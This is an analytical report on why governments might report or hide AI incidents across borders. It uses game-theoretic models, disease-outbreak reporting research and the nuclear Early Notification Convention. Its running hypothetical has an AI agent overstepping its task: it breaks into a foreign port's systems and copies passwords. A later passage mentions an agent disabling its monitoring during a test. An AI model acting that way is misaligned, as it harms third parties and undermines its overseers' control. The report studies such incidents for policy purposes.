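# Incentives to report or conceal AI incidents across borders

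## What cross-border incident reporting is, and two kinds of cooperation problem

Cross-border incident reporting means telling another country that an artificial intelligence (AI) system has caused harm there, or could have. Governments already have similar duties for nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks. The practice is new for AI, and how much governments report will depend largely on what they expect to gain or lose by doing so.

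Suppose a company in one country, Northland, uses an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks on computers with little supervision, to look for weaknesses in the company's own software. Because of a setup mistake, the agent reaches the open internet, breaks into the computers of a port in a second country, Southland, copies some passwords, and stops when its time runs out. The cranes keep working and nobody at the port notices. A week later an engineer at the company reads the logs and sees what happened, but at that point only a handful of the company's employees know.

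News of the break-in has to pass through several people before it reaches Southland's government, and any of them can stop it. The engineer decides whether to tell a manager. The managers decide whether the event counts as an incident and, if so, whether to tell Northland's regulator, the port, or nobody. If the regulator hears of it, its officials decide whether to tell the parts of government that deal with foreign states. Northland's ministers then decide whether and how soon to tell Southland, and whether to disclose only that a break-in occurred or also which company's agent did it and how. Southland has to decide whether to believe the message and how to respond. It could quietly have the port change its passwords, but everyone earlier in the chain knows that it could also demand compensation or announce the break-in publicly.

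An **AI incident** is an event in which an AI system's failure, misuse, theft or unexpected action causes harm or could have done so. An incident that could have caused harm but did not is a **near miss**. (The port case is hard to classify as harm or near miss because the cranes never stopped, but the agent did take the passwords.) Northland, where the company has its seat, is the **home state**, and Southland, which the incident harms or may harm, is the **affected state**. **Notification** means telling another state, directly or through an international body, that an incident has happened. Northland's message to Southland is therefore a notification, but the company's report to its own regulator is not.

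Experts have not settled on these definitions. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found no consensus as of July 2025. They count near misses as incidents but set aside cases where an outsider compromises the AI system. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, point out that laws and databases differ on whether near misses qualify. There is a good case for including them when the concern is risk to other countries. Gomez and colleagues tested ten incidents against criteria for when an AI incident calls for an international response. In one, a platform for AI agents had left its database exposed. The actual harm was modest, 2 or 3 on a five-level scale, but it could have reached 4 or 5 if someone had exploited the flaw, and systems in other countries may have similar flaws. Model theft also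 belongs in the definition because the thief can run the model in another country.

The developer of an AI system often cannot see the harm an incident causes. Gomez and Machado (2026), in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, give the example of a developer who discovers that someone has stolen a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. That developer will probably never see what harm follows. The affected state may see the damage without knowing that an AI system was involved. Developers are also not always the first to know about an incident. Gomez and Machado mention state-run influence campaigns that left no signal in any developer's systems and that only intelligence services and investigative journalists detected.

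### Duties to a regulator and duties between states

A law can oblige the company to tell its own regulator, or it can oblige the home state to tell the affected state. Most existing law on AI incidents does only the former. When Wei and Heim surveyed the field in July 2025, China and the European Union were the only jurisdictions that had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI. Chinese rules of August 2023 have providers report illegal content to the government, and the EU's AI Act has them report "serious incidents" to national regulators. California has since introduced a category of "critical safety incidents" for the most advanced models, in a law known as SB 53. (How these laws define a serious incident is a large subject of its own.)

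A purely domestic duty requires a report only to the home state's regulator and gives Southland no right to be told. It does change the home state's position, because a government that has received a report can no longer claim it didn't know about the incident if Southland later finds out.

International bodies have mostly called for reporting without setting it up. Wei and Heim list a United Nations advisory group that wanted a global incident reporting system, and a monitor from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) that searches the web for media accounts of AI incidents. The monitor is useful, but it can only collect incidents that journalists have already found, so it would miss the port break-in. The alert channel that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 is a step towards a reporting duty between states.

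Older fields went further by requiring states to report. The Early Notification Convention of 1986 obliges states to notify others of nuclear accidents that may release radiation across borders, and the International Health Regulations (IHR) require states to report certain disease outbreaks to the World Health Organization. States could write a similar duty for AI, but it is less clear whether they would comply with it.

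### Coordination and collaboration

Stein (1982) asked in *Coordination and collaboration* why self-interested states, with no government above them, ever bind themselves to joint rules. Stein answered that states sometimes do worse by choosing separately than they could by choosing together. This can happen for different reasons, which determine what sort of agreement will work.

In a **coordination problem**, all sides want to act alike, and once they have agreed how, none gains by breaking the agreement. For example, two neighbouring states plan railways that will meet at the border. State A prefers a broad gauge and state B a narrow one, but both care far more that the tracks join up. In the table, higher numbers are better, and A's number comes first.

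| | B builds broad | B builds narrow |
|---|---|---|
| **A builds broad** | 4, 3 | 1, 1 |
| **A builds narrow** | 1, 1 | 3, 4 |

Once both have settled on broad, B's payoff would fall from 3 to 1 if it switched alone. The same holds for A if they settle on narrow. Each outcome is an equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing its choice while the other keeps its own. The two sides may disagree bitterly over which equilibrium to pick, but they do so before the agreement. Afterwards a convention is enough, and nobody needs inspectors. A state that does depart from the convention will do so openly, accepting a loss to push the other towards its preferred gauge. Stein's examples include driving on the right, where nobody minds which side of the road is chosen, and the rule that flight control centres must have enough English-speakers on duty to talk to foreign pilots.

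In a **collaboration problem**, everyone gains if everyone complies, but each party gains more by breaking the agreement while the others keep it. The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma, and an example is a treaty between two states to limit their weapons.

| | B keeps the treaty | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the treaty** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A cheats** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps the treaty, A gets 4 by cheating and 3 by complying. If B cheats, A gets 2 by cheating and 1 by complying. A therefore does better by cheating whatever B does. The same is true for B, so they get 2 each when they could have had 3. A promise does not help, because each knows the other has a reason to break it. Unlike the railway builder, a party that cheats wants to keep the breach secret. Stein therefore expected such agreements to need a strict definition of cheating, ways to observe it, and procedures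 for checking compliance. The arms control agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union had these provisions, and so did the International Coffee Agreement, under which countries shared out the coffee market.

In *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma*, Snidal (1985) objected that scholars were treating the prisoner's dilemma as the only problem of cooperation. Snidal compared it with coordination problems in settings with more options and players, repeated play, and states of unequal power. The two kinds of problem were found to lead to institutions that differ in how stable they are, how well they adapt and what formal machinery they need.

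The two kinds of problem call for different incident-reporting treaties. If Northland and Southland both want incident reports to get through, the treaty would mainly need to set up a contact point on each side, a common form and an agreed language, and both countries would comply without enforcement. If each would rather hide its own incidents while hearing about the other's, neither would use the contact points. The treaty would then also need a way to detect hidden incidents and a penalty for hiding them.

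The penalty need not come from a court. States deal with each other year after year, and one that catches the other cheating can stop complying itself. A little arithmetic shows what this requires. Treat the numbers in the treaty table as amounts, and suppose that a state which discovers a cheat never complies again. Cheating once earns 1 extra now (4 instead of 3). If the other side notices, it costs 1 in every later year (2 instead of 3). Let *p* be the chance that the other side notices, and let *d* be what a payoff of 1 next year is worth today. The expected loss is *p* × *d*/(1 − *d*), and complying pays only if that loss is at least 1, which works out as

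*d* ≥ 1/(1 + *p*).

If every cheat is discovered, next year has to count for at least half as much as this year, and if only one in four is, at least four-fifths as much. If none is discovered, no amount of patience is enough. Under a duty to report, *p* is the chance that somebody else discovers an incident the home state has kept quiet.

Stein doubted that repetition alone would often be enough to sustain cooperation between states, because the stakes are high and a state that fears for its survival cannot count on an endless series of future rounds. He called an agreement self-enforcing only if breaking it hurts the breaker immediately, whatever the others do, so an agreement that rests on fear of later retaliation does not qualify.

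Rivalry makes cooperation harder. Suppose each state in the treaty table cares only about its lead over the other. That lead is zero whether both comply or both cheat, so neither state has a reason to want the treaty. Stein's account assumes that states care about how well they themselves do, so it doesn't apply to pairs of states that care only about which is ahead.

In an **assurance game**, each side likes mutual cooperation best but will hold back if it doubts the other will cooperate. Each state therefore reports incidents if it is sure the other will too. The remedy is information about intentions, and *Interests, Power, Knowledge* (Hasenclever, Mayer and Rittberger, 1996) cites the superpowers' arrangements for preventing accidental war as an example.

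*Interests, power, and multilateralism* (Martin, 1992) uses the term **suasion game** for a situation in which one side gets the outcome it wants without cooperating, and the other side can change that only with threats or promises. The United States was the dissatisfied side when it restricted high-technology exports to the Eastern bloc. Its smaller allies could safely go on selling, so the United States tied Marshall Plan aid to their export controls.

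Hasenclever and colleagues report that the political scientist Michael Zürn tried to rank the four games by how likely states are to build a lasting arrangement in each. Assurance ranks highest, followed by coordination, collaboration and suasion. A research team in Tübingen found some support for this sort of claim in thirteen policy areas, most of them in East–West relations before 1989, where the type of game held up well against rival explanations. But states eventually reached an arrangement in all thirteen areas, so these cases offer little evidence about why other attempts fail.

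### Which game is incident reporting?

*Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) argues that nearly every international agreement involves both coordination and collaboration. States first bargain over which of many possible deals to adopt, which resembles the railway table, and then have to hold each other to it, which resembles the treaty table. This seems right for AI incidents, because governments would have to agree on which events to report and how quickly before anyone could break the rule. Fearon also found that a state that cares more about the future is more willing to keep a deal but may bargain for longer, since it will have to live with the terms.

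Still, Fearon accepted that a few agreements, such as air traffic guidelines, more or less enforce themselves once they exist. Whether a duty to report would do the same depends on the payoffs, which can change. Stein describes how sharing radio frequencies went from a coordination problem to a collaboration problem. Countries used to take whatever frequencies were free, but the number of states grew and the band filled up. Some governments then preferred a jammed signal to no signal at all, and they called for planned allocation instead.

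Something similar may be true within AI. A government might be glad to warn its neighbours about a runaway agent that it cannot stop alone, but much less glad to admit that someone has stolen a model from one of its military suppliers. Analysts should therefore work out which of the four games fits each kind of incident, rather than assign a single payoff table to all of them.

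## When a state gains by reporting and when by staying silent

Suppose Northland's ministers learn of the port break-in and must decide whether to tell Southland. If they do, Southland's engineers could check whether the agent left anything running, and Northland would avoid any harm that might later come back to it. Call the value of this help and avoided harm *a*. Northland would also lose from how others react. Southland may demand compensation or ban the company's products, other countries may do the same, and rivals may learn what Northland's agents can do. Call this loss *c*. Reporting is therefore worth *a* − *c*.

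Silence costs nothing if nobody finds out. If somebody does, which happens with probability *q*, Northland faces the same reactions and also pays a penalty *s* for having hidden the incident, such as a fine or a loss of trust. By then it is too late for the help to be worth anything. Silence therefore costs *q*(*c* + *s*) on average, and Northland does at least as well by reporting when

*a* + *qs* ≥ (1 − *q*)*c*.

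The left side is the help plus the penalty that Northland can expect to escape. The right side counts the cost of reactions only for the cases where the secret would have held, because in the other cases Northland would have paid that cost anyway. Solving for *q* gives the lowest detection rate at which reporting pays:

*q*\* = (*c* − *a*)/(*c* + *s*).

If *a* is at least as large as *c*, the state reports even when it is sure nobody would find out. It then only has to choose a channel, which is a coordination problem.

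As an invented example, let *c* = 10, *a* = 2 and *s* = 5, in a common unit for money and embarrassment. Then *q*\* is 8/15, or about 0.53, so reporting is the better choice only if outsiders would discover more than half of all hidden incidents. Reporting leaves Northland 8 worse off. If outsiders discover one in five hidden incidents, silence leaves it only 3 worse off on average, so it keeps quiet.

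Halving *c* to 5 lowers *q*\* to 0.3, and raising *a* from 2 to 6 instead lowers it to 0.27. Both values are still too high for Northland to report. Halving *c* and raising *a* to 4 lowers *q*\* to 0.1, and Northland reports. The table shows how far each quantity would have to change on its own.

| Quantity | In the example | Needed for reporting to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Help and avoided harm, *a* | 2 | 7 |
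| Cost of reactions, *c* | 10 | 3.75 |
| Penalty for hiding, *s* | 5 | 30 |
| Chance of discovery, *q* | 0.2 | 0.53 |

The penalty has to grow sixfold because a state faces it only when someone catches the state concealing an incident. When detection rates are low, a treaty that relies on harsh penalties would probably achieve less than one that makes reporting less burdensome or more useful to the reporting state.

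### Why the cost can rise with the reward

Although *a* and *c* are separate in the formula, they may not be between competitors. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) lists the risks of working with a rival on AI safety: a state may expose secrets about strategic technology, help the rival's AI more than its own, or give the rival an opening to do harm. An incident report carries some of the same risks. To explain how an agent got into the port, Northland may have to reveal how good its agents are at breaking in.

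*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models warnings that give away that kind of information. The model concerns two companies, though two rival governments would be in much the same position. One company has solid evidence of a dangerous capability and decides whether to publish a warning. Publishing lets defenders fix the weakness, which makes an accident that would hurt both companies less likely. But dangerous findings turn up more often in advanced projects, so a competitor that reads the warning may conclude that it is behind and speed up its own research. This hurts the company most when it is ahead, so companies with advanced projects withhold their findings more often than others do.

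The competitor takes this into account. Over a wide range of conditions, it speeds up after some warnings but not all, because if it always did, so many advanced laboratories would keep quiet that the remaining warnings would no longer be worth speeding up for. If a government pays laboratories to report, more of them do, but the competitor also speeds up more often after each warning. Within that range, doubling what a laboratory gains from reporting quadruples how often the competitor speeds up. An observer who checked only whether the warnings were accurate, or how advanced the reporting laboratories were, would miss this increase.

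Ding also finds that if a laboratory's only gain from reporting is a lower risk of the shared accident, voluntary warnings always reduce that risk, because a laboratory that expected the opposite would have stayed silent. Adding a confidential channel can also make the competitor much less likely to react to each public warning. The evidence that competitors respond to such hints is thin but suggestive. OpenAI says it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

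### When both sides have incidents

So far, only Northland has had an incident to report or hide. Now suppose that Southland's companies also run agents and that each state has one incident. Hearing about the other's incident is worth *b* = 9 to a state, because the warning lets it protect itself. The other numbers stay the same, so outsiders still discover one in five hidden incidents. Northland's payoff is listed first.

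| | Southland reports | Southland conceals |
|---|---|---|
| **Northland reports** | 1, 1 | −8, 6 |
| **Northland conceals** | 6, −8 | −3, −3 |

If both states report, each gains 9 from the other's report and loses 8 from its own, which leaves 1. A state that conceals while the other reports gains the same 9 but loses only 3, which leaves 6. This is a prisoner's dilemma because, whatever the other does, each state is better off by 5 if it conceals, so both conceal and end up at −3.

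The value of the other side's reports doesn't affect this choice, because Northland receives the 9 whether or not it reports. The choice still depends on comparing −8 with −3. Halving *c* reduces the gain from concealing from 5 to 1, but the dilemma remains. Also raising *a* to 4 removes the dilemma, because each side then prefers to report whatever the other does.

The other side's reports start to matter if they depend on one's own. Let the two states play the same game every year, and suppose that a state which discovers a concealment never reports again. (The other then has no reason to report either.) By concealing once, Northland gains 5 now. If Southland notices, Northland gets −3 instead of 1 in every later year, a loss of 4 a year. With *p* again the chance that Southland notices and *d* the weight on next year (the discount factor), reporting holds when

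5 ≤ 4*p* × *d*/(1 − *d*), or *d* ≥ 5/(5 + 4*p*).

The value of *d* must be at least 5/9 (about 0.56) if Southland notices every concealment, and at least 0.86 if it notices one in five. The first figure is a benchmark based on the assumption that Southland eventually learns of every concealment, perhaps from spies whose findings it cannot publish, while the chance that Northland incurs *c* and *s* stays at one in five. If every concealment became public at once, *q* would be 1 and Northland would report even without considering the future.

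In the game, the required discount factor is 0.86 when each side has one incident every year. If each side has one only every other year on average, the gain from hiding an incident is the same, but there are half as many future reports to lose, so the required discount factor rises to about 0.93. A state therefore risks less by hiding an incident when incidents are rarer. A minister who expects to leave office in two years may also not care much about those future reports.

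In principle, repeated interaction encourages truthful reporting. *Reporting Infectious Diseases Truthfully to Reduce Public Psychological Panic* (He, 2023) extends a one-round model of outbreak reporting to infinitely many rounds and finds countries more willing to report truthfully. *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2023) derives a limit on how strong players' incentives can be, based on how much they value the future and how precisely they can observe each other.

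Reciprocity of this kind works well for tariffs because exporters notice a new tariff at the border. It is much harder to retaliate against a hidden AI incident. If Northland reports nothing for three years, it may have had no incidents, or it may have hidden four. Southland will rarely retaliate if it waits for proof, but if it stops reporting on suspicion alone, two honest states could permanently stop sharing because one had a few years without incidents. A promise to share as long as the other side does is therefore only about as useful as each side's ability to detect what the other withholds.

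### A model from disease outbreaks

Economists have studied the same decision for epidemics. Malani and Laxminarayan (2011), in *Incentives for Reporting Infectious Disease Outbreaks*, model a government with private but imperfect evidence of a local outbreak. An earlier draft, *Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks* (2007), models three players: the country where the disease appears, its trading partners as a group, and the World Health Organization (WHO).

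In the game, the country first decides how much to spend on looking for disease, and the WHO may subsidise the search. If an outbreak then occurs and the country detects it, the country chooses whether to report it. If it reports, the WHO sends medical help, which makes a full epidemic less likely, and trading partners cut trade and travel to keep the disease out. If it doesn't report, it gets no medical help.

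Let *H* be the loss of life at home that the medical help can be expected to prevent, *S* the cost of the restrictions that follow a report, and *R* the cost of any restrictions that partners impose without one, all measured on the same scale. The country reports if

*H* ≥ *S* − *R*.

Here *H* corresponds to *a*, and *S* to *c*. *H* includes only deaths at home, although an epidemic may kill many people abroad, and the partners ignore the losses their restrictions cause the country. Both omissions make reporting less attractive than it would be if everyone counted all the losses. The first omission applies directly to the port case. If the stolen passwords can harm only Southland, *a* is small for Northland however much the warning is worth to Southland.

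Promises to react mildly are also hard to believe. In the model, the partners choose their restrictions after the report arrives, when it is in their interest to keep the disease out. The WHO can't use its medical help as a bargaining tool either, because once it knows of an outbreak it wants to send help anyway. An affected state that has just learned of an AI incident is in a similar position, even if it promised beforehand to react mildly to those who report.

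The model's least obvious result is that the trade restrictions *R* can encourage reporting. When partners cut trade because they fear that a country has missed or hidden an outbreak, the country loses trade even if it stays silent, so reporting costs it less by comparison. In 2005, for example, Vietnam banned poultry from 16 countries over bird flu, a ban that Malani and Laxminarayan class as a restriction imposed before any outbreak in animals.

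The reporting formula above can take this into account. Let *r* be what general suspicion costs Northland while its secret holds. The detection rate it needs becomes

*q*\* = (*c* − *a* − *r*)/(*c* + *s* − *r*).

With *r* = 3 and the other numbers as before, *q*\* falls from 0.53 to 0.42. If ports everywhere already kept Northland's agents out as a precaution, Northland would have less to lose by admitting that one had misbehaved. Laxminarayan and Malani's own summary for general readers, *The Right Combination of Carrots and Sticks* (2009), therefore advises against limiting such precautionary restrictions and favours better medical help and perhaps payments to offset the cost of a report.

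**False alarms** change the calculation because a positive test may be wrong. The country then suffers the restrictions and gets nothing from the medical help, since there is no outbreak to contain. If *m* is the chance that a positive test reflects a real outbreak, the condition for reporting becomes

*mH* ≥ *S* − *R*.

Countries where outbreaks are common have a higher *m*, so some countries may report while others with the same test result keep quiet. Better tests also raise *m*, but they make a report more convincing, so partners respond with harsher restrictions, and they make the absence of a report more reassuring, so partners relax their precautions. Together, these effects raise *S* and lower *R*.

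Take another invented example, with *H* = 6, *m* = 0.5, *S* = 5 and *R* = 2. Both sides of the condition equal 3, so the country only just reports. Suppose a better test raises *m* to 0.8, and partners respond by raising *S* to 7 and lowering *R* to 1. The left side is now 4.8 and the right side 6, so the country stays silent. Malani and Laxminarayan show that better tests could make reporting more or less likely, and could even increase the expected number of deaths.

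Tools that let a company establish with near certainty that its agent broke into a foreign network might discourage reporting. An engineer with an ambiguous log can report it as a possible problem, and foreign governments will give it less weight. A report with conclusive forensic evidence is more useful to Southland, but it also gives Southland's lawyers a stronger case.

Rumours work differently because the country does not control them. A rumour of an outbreak leads partners to impose restrictions even without a report, which again reduces the difference between the consequences of reporting and of staying silent. Malani and Laxminarayan conclude that this sort of informal surveillance is less likely than better tests to discourage disclosure.

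A country that does not intend to report incidents also has less reason to look for them. In the model it stops looking altogether, but only because it has no way to fight an outbreak alone. A government usually has other reasons to know what its AI companies' agents are doing. Still, an official who expects a finding to bring only trouble may prefer not to order an investigation.

Malani and Laxminarayan leave the penalty *s* out of their model. They assume that nobody punishes a country after a full epidemic, partly because punishment would look cruel when so many of its people have died. Other states might be just as lenient after an AI disaster that hit the home state as hard as its neighbours, and *s* would then be smallest for the worst incidents. The model also has only one round and assumes that the country cannot affect how likely an outbreak is. The second assumption is clearly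 wrong for AI, since companies can do a lot to prevent incidents. The model's predictions about restrictions and medical help seem to hold at least roughly in practice. According to Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani's *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (2014), African countries reported less meningitis after new travel requirements and more once vaccines were on offer.

### Why silence does not give the secret away

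A well-known argument in economics is that none of this should matter, because people will read silence as bad news. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version in 1981. Suppose inspectors give ten laboratories certificates with safety scores from 1 to 10, a different score for each, and every laboratory can publish its certificate or keep it private. If all ten stay silent, the public assumes an average score of 5.5, so the laboratories with 6 or more publish. The public now knows that the silent ones have scores of 1 to 5, with an average of 3, so those with 4 and 5 publish as well. This continues until only the laboratory with a score of 1 is silent, and everyone knows its score too. Economists call this **unravelling**.

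If states disclosed their small AI incidents to avoid being suspected of large ones, treaties would hardly need a duty to report.

*Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that disclosure costs stop the process only if they exceed what some informed parties would gain by disclosing. The costs may well be that high for an incident that leads to sanctions.

A more serious problem is that the public in the example knows that every laboratory has a certificate, whereas Southland does not know whether Northland has had an incident. Unravelling fails when the sender may have no evidence and cannot prove that it has none, a result that *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) traces through the literature from Ronald Dye's 1985 work onwards. Suppose Southland puts the chance of an incident at 5 percent in any given year. If Northland hides every incident, Southland's estimate stays at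 5 percent after a silent year. If Northland reports half of its incidents, a silent year lowers the estimate to 2.6 percent.

The suspicion that silence creates is therefore too weak to force disclosure. If Southland takes precautions in proportion to a 5 percent risk, Northland might lose 5 percent of *c*, or 0.5. Setting *r* to 0.5 lowers *q*\* only from 0.53 to 0.52.

Asking each state to declare every year that it had no incidents would not solve this, because a state can't easily prove that nothing happened, even though it can prove that an incident did by handing over the logs. Malani and Laxminarayan make the same point about disease, where a country can easily fake a negative test. A false declaration might carry a heavier penalty than silence, but only if somebody discovered it was false.

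Unravelling becomes more plausible once outsiders know that something has happened. If the port finds traces of an AI agent in its systems and Southland asks the few countries whose companies could have built it, a refusal to answer looks bad, because Southland knows that a company in one of those countries built the agent. Outside detection can therefore catch a state that hides an incident, and even a partial discovery makes continued silence informative.

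Malani and Laxminarayan suggest another way to start the process. If the WHO could audit a country's disease surveillance and credibly report its risk of an outbreak, the safest countries would ask for audits to escape their partners' precautions. Partners would then become more suspicious of the unaudited countries, so the safest of those would ask for audits too, and under some conditions every country except the riskiest would end up audited. For AI, inspectors would read laboratories' incident logs. This would work only if states trusted the inspectors with the other information in those logs, and if precautions against unaudited countries were burdensome enough that states would accept audits to escape them. Neither condition holds between the main AI powers today.

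### Four types of incident

The reporting formula gives different results for different incidents. The values below are guesses, with *s* set at 5 throughout. The predictions based on them are hypotheses to test against evidence from other fields and recent AI incidents.

| Incident | *c* | *a* | *q*\* | Guessed *q* | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft or misuse by criminals | 5 | 6 | none needed | 0.5 | reports |
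| Agent loose abroad, still running | 10 | 8 | 0.13 | 0.5 | reports |
| Agent loose abroad, already stopped | 10 | 2 | 0.53 | 0.2 | conceals |
| Failure inside a laboratory, no outside trace | 6 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.02 | conceals |
| Military failure that could look like an attack | 20 | 25 | none needed | 0.9 | reports |
| Other military failure | 20 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.3 | conceals |

**Theft or misuse by criminals** is the easiest case. If a gang steals a model or uses one to defraud banks in several countries, the home state is a victim too and wants foreign police to help catch the gang. Most of the blame falls on the criminals. Gomez and colleagues would escalate the theft of a model's weights without waiting for proof of harm. Pooling information also raises *a*, since the home state knows what the thieves took and the affected state sees what they do with it. The prediction is weaker if the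 theft shows that a company ignored basic security, and it may fail if the thief is a foreign intelligence service and the home state would rather not reveal what it lost.

Whether Northland gains by reporting an **agent loose on foreign systems** depends on timing. While the agent is still running, Northland may need people in Southland to disconnect machines, and each hour of delay adds to the harm and probably to what Northland eventually has to pay. Once the agent has stopped, as in the port case, most of the benefit of reporting is gone, but admitting what happened is as damaging as ever. Northland's reason to report is therefore strongest at the start, when it also knows least and has most reason to fear a false alarm. Officials who wait until they are certain may no longer want to report.

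For a **failure inside a laboratory** that leaves no outside trace, such as an agent disabling its monitoring during a test, the risk of detection does little to encourage reporting. Even with *c* at only 6, outsiders would have to discover nearly half of such failures, and they may discover almost none. Reporting mostly helps others learn, which benefits the home state only a little. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI agents, doubts that any voluntary system will get developers to share near misses that could hurt their reputation, and concludes that governments will have to require some disclosure. That may work inside one country, where a regulator can demand records. Nobody has that power between countries, so reducing *c* is probably more promising, for example by letting states report through a confidential channel or leave out the company's name.

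Reporting a military failure usually harms a state the most, because the report reveals both what a weapon can do and how it goes wrong. The framework that Gomez and colleagues tested follows the exemptions in existing regulation, so it discards a case of military AI targeting before assessing the harm. A reporting duty built on similar lines would not cover military failures. But if an autonomous drone strays across a border and the other side may take it for the start of an attack, the home state has a very strong reason to explain quickly, since silence could lead to war. Secrecy also achieves little when the drone is on the other side's radar. States might therefore report their most dangerous military failures readily and hide nearly all the others.

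### A few senders and many receivers

In the repeated game, both states had the same number of incidents. In practice, a few countries build and run the most capable AI systems, and most others would receive reports but have few to send.

Let Northland have one incident a year, as before, and let Southland have only a fraction *f* as many. Northland gets 9*f* − 8 a year if both always report and −3 if neither does. It therefore prefers mutual reporting only if *f* is more than 5/9, which means Southland must have more than five incidents for every nine of Northland's. If Southland has one for every ten, mutual reporting leaves Northland at −7.1, and it would rather have no arrangement. Southland's threat to stop reporting cannot change this, however patient Northland is, because Northland is better off when neither reports.

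Keohane's *Reciprocity in international relations* distinguishes specific reciprocity, in which named partners exchange things of equivalent value, from diffuse reciprocity, which rests on general expectations of give and take. Most receivers have no reports of equivalent value to offer an AI power, so they would have to offer or threaten something else. A large market such as the European Union could make access to it depend on prompt reports, much as the United States once tied Marshall Plan aid to its allies' export controls. A small country that relies on foreign AI companies for its hospitals and banks could hardly threaten to do without them. It may do best to raise *a* by being useful when something goes wrong, with a contact who answers at night and technicians who can disconnect a machine.

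Reporting is also riskier for a state when more governments receive the report. News that goes to a hundred governments will probably reach the press and the sender's rivals, and each government will decide separately how to react. Malani and Laxminarayan treat trading partners as a dispersed group that cannot coordinate its response with the WHO. The same would be true of a hundred affected states, and none of them could promise that the others would show restraint. An AI power might therefore quietly tell one or two governments and not the others, even if the others run the same software.

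The exchange is more balanced between two AI powers, because each has incidents the other would like to hear about. But they also have the most to fear from what a report reveals about their technology, so *b* and *c* are both likely to be high.

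## How states notify each other of nuclear accidents

Governments have had a binding duty to warn each other of nuclear accidents since 1986. Some accidents were obvious from abroad and others left hardly any trace outside the country where they happened, so comparing how states reported them is a first test of whether states report mainly when they expect to be found out.

### Chernobyl

According to Malone's *The Chernobyl Accident*, the disaster began at 1:23 a.m. on 26 April 1986, in the fourth reactor at the Chernobyl plant in Soviet Ukraine. The reactor had no steel and concrete shield, so when it burst open, radioactive material rose freely into the air and the wind carried some of it to Scandinavia. On the morning of 28 April, workers at Sweden's Forsmark nuclear plant measured abnormally high radiation and first suspected a leak at their own plant. Once the Swedes had ruled that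 out, they asked Moscow for an explanation.

At about nine that evening, nearly 68 hours after the explosion, Soviet television reported in a few sentences that an accident had damaged a reactor at Chernobyl. According to the newsletter The Option Space, the Soviet government admitted the accident only after Swedish pressure, then played down its severity, and did not disclose the full extent until a meeting with international officials on 25 August.

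The Soviet leadership had known of the accident since Saturday. A government commission reached the site that evening, and on Sunday afternoon buses evacuated nearly 50,000 people from Pripyat, the town next to the plant. Plant managers had at first reported that the reactor was intact. That may explain some of the first day's delay, but it doesn't explain why the leadership stayed silent after the evacuation.

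Moscow's reasons for keeping quiet about Chernobyl are less clear. Secrecy about nuclear accidents was routine. When a tank of radioactive waste exploded at the Mayak plutonium plant in the Urals in 1957, the Soviet Union did not officially admit it until 1989. Officials in 1986 probably also wanted to avoid panic at home. A warning would have gained the Soviet Union little, since Sweden could do nothing about a burning reactor in Ukraine. But if the government had expected foreign instruments to detect the cloud within two days, it would also have had little to gain by waiting. Either Moscow underestimated the chance of discovery, or nobody with the authority to speak was considering it.

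With a prompt warning, governments in the cloud's path could have used those two days to tell farmers to keep cows off contaminated grass and prepare to test milk before the fallout arrived.

### What the treaty requires

Five months later, on 26 September 1986, a special session of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Vienna body through which governments cooperate on nuclear matters, adopted the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* and a companion convention on emergency assistance.

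Under Article 1, the duty applies only if the accident involves listed facilities or activities under a state's jurisdiction or control, including those of private companies. Radioactive material must have escaped or be likely to escape, and the release must have crossed a border, or be capable of crossing one, in a way that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The list covers any nuclear reactor, wherever it is, facilities for nuclear fuel and waste, the transport and storage of fuel and waste, radioisotopes for industry, medicine and research, and radioisotopes that power spacecraft.

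The treaty sets no dose or quantity of material above which an accident has "radiological safety significance" and must be reported, and no outside body decides whether an accident qualifies. The state that had the accident judges this first, usually before anyone else has the data to challenge it.

The lawyer Berthold Moser noted in a 1989 article (reprinted in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA's *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period*, 2006) that a probable release is enough to trigger the treaty's duty to notify, even without actual harm. The duty can therefore begin while operators are still trying to prevent a release, but it doesn't clearly cover a near miss they have already brought under control, because a release is no longer likely. A law journal note from the period, *Chernobyl: Its Implications for International Atomic Energy Regulation*, recommended amending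 the treaty to cover all nuclear incidents as well as accidents.

Article 2 requires the home state to notify the IAEA "forthwith" and, directly or through the agency, the states that the accident affects or may affect. The notice must give the nature of the accident, the time and, where appropriate, the exact location. The home state must then "promptly" send any information it has that would help those states limit the consequences. The IAEA forwards the first notice to all parties and its own members, and supplies the later details on request.

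Article 5 lists the details to be reported: the facility, the assumed or established cause, the make-up and height of the release, the weather, environmental measurements, protective measures, and how the release will probably develop. The home state must provide only the data it has at the time and add to them later, so it can't delay reporting because its investigation is unfinished. It can also mark information as confidential, which restricts how the recipients may use it.

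Each party and the IAEA must name a contact point that is available around the clock. The home state must answer an affected state's follow-up questions promptly, as far as is reasonably practicable. Under Article 8, a state that has no nuclear activities but borders a nuclear state outside the treaty can ask the IAEA to look into setting up a radiation monitoring system for it. This is the only part of the treaty meant to help a country detect an accident that its neighbour has no duty to report.

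Article 3 lets states give notice of other nuclear accidents if they wish. Moser explains that these include accidents with nuclear weapons and weapon tests, because the states that had such weapons would not accept international rules for them. The exception does not cover all military accidents. Moser reads Article 1 as covering both military and civilian use of the facilities it lists, which include reactors "wherever located", such as on a warship.

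The treaty has no inspectors and no penalties. If a dispute over its meaning lasts a year, either side can take it to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but a state can opt out when it joins. More than 30 parties, including the United States, Russia, China and France, have opted out, according to the Dutch government's treaty database.

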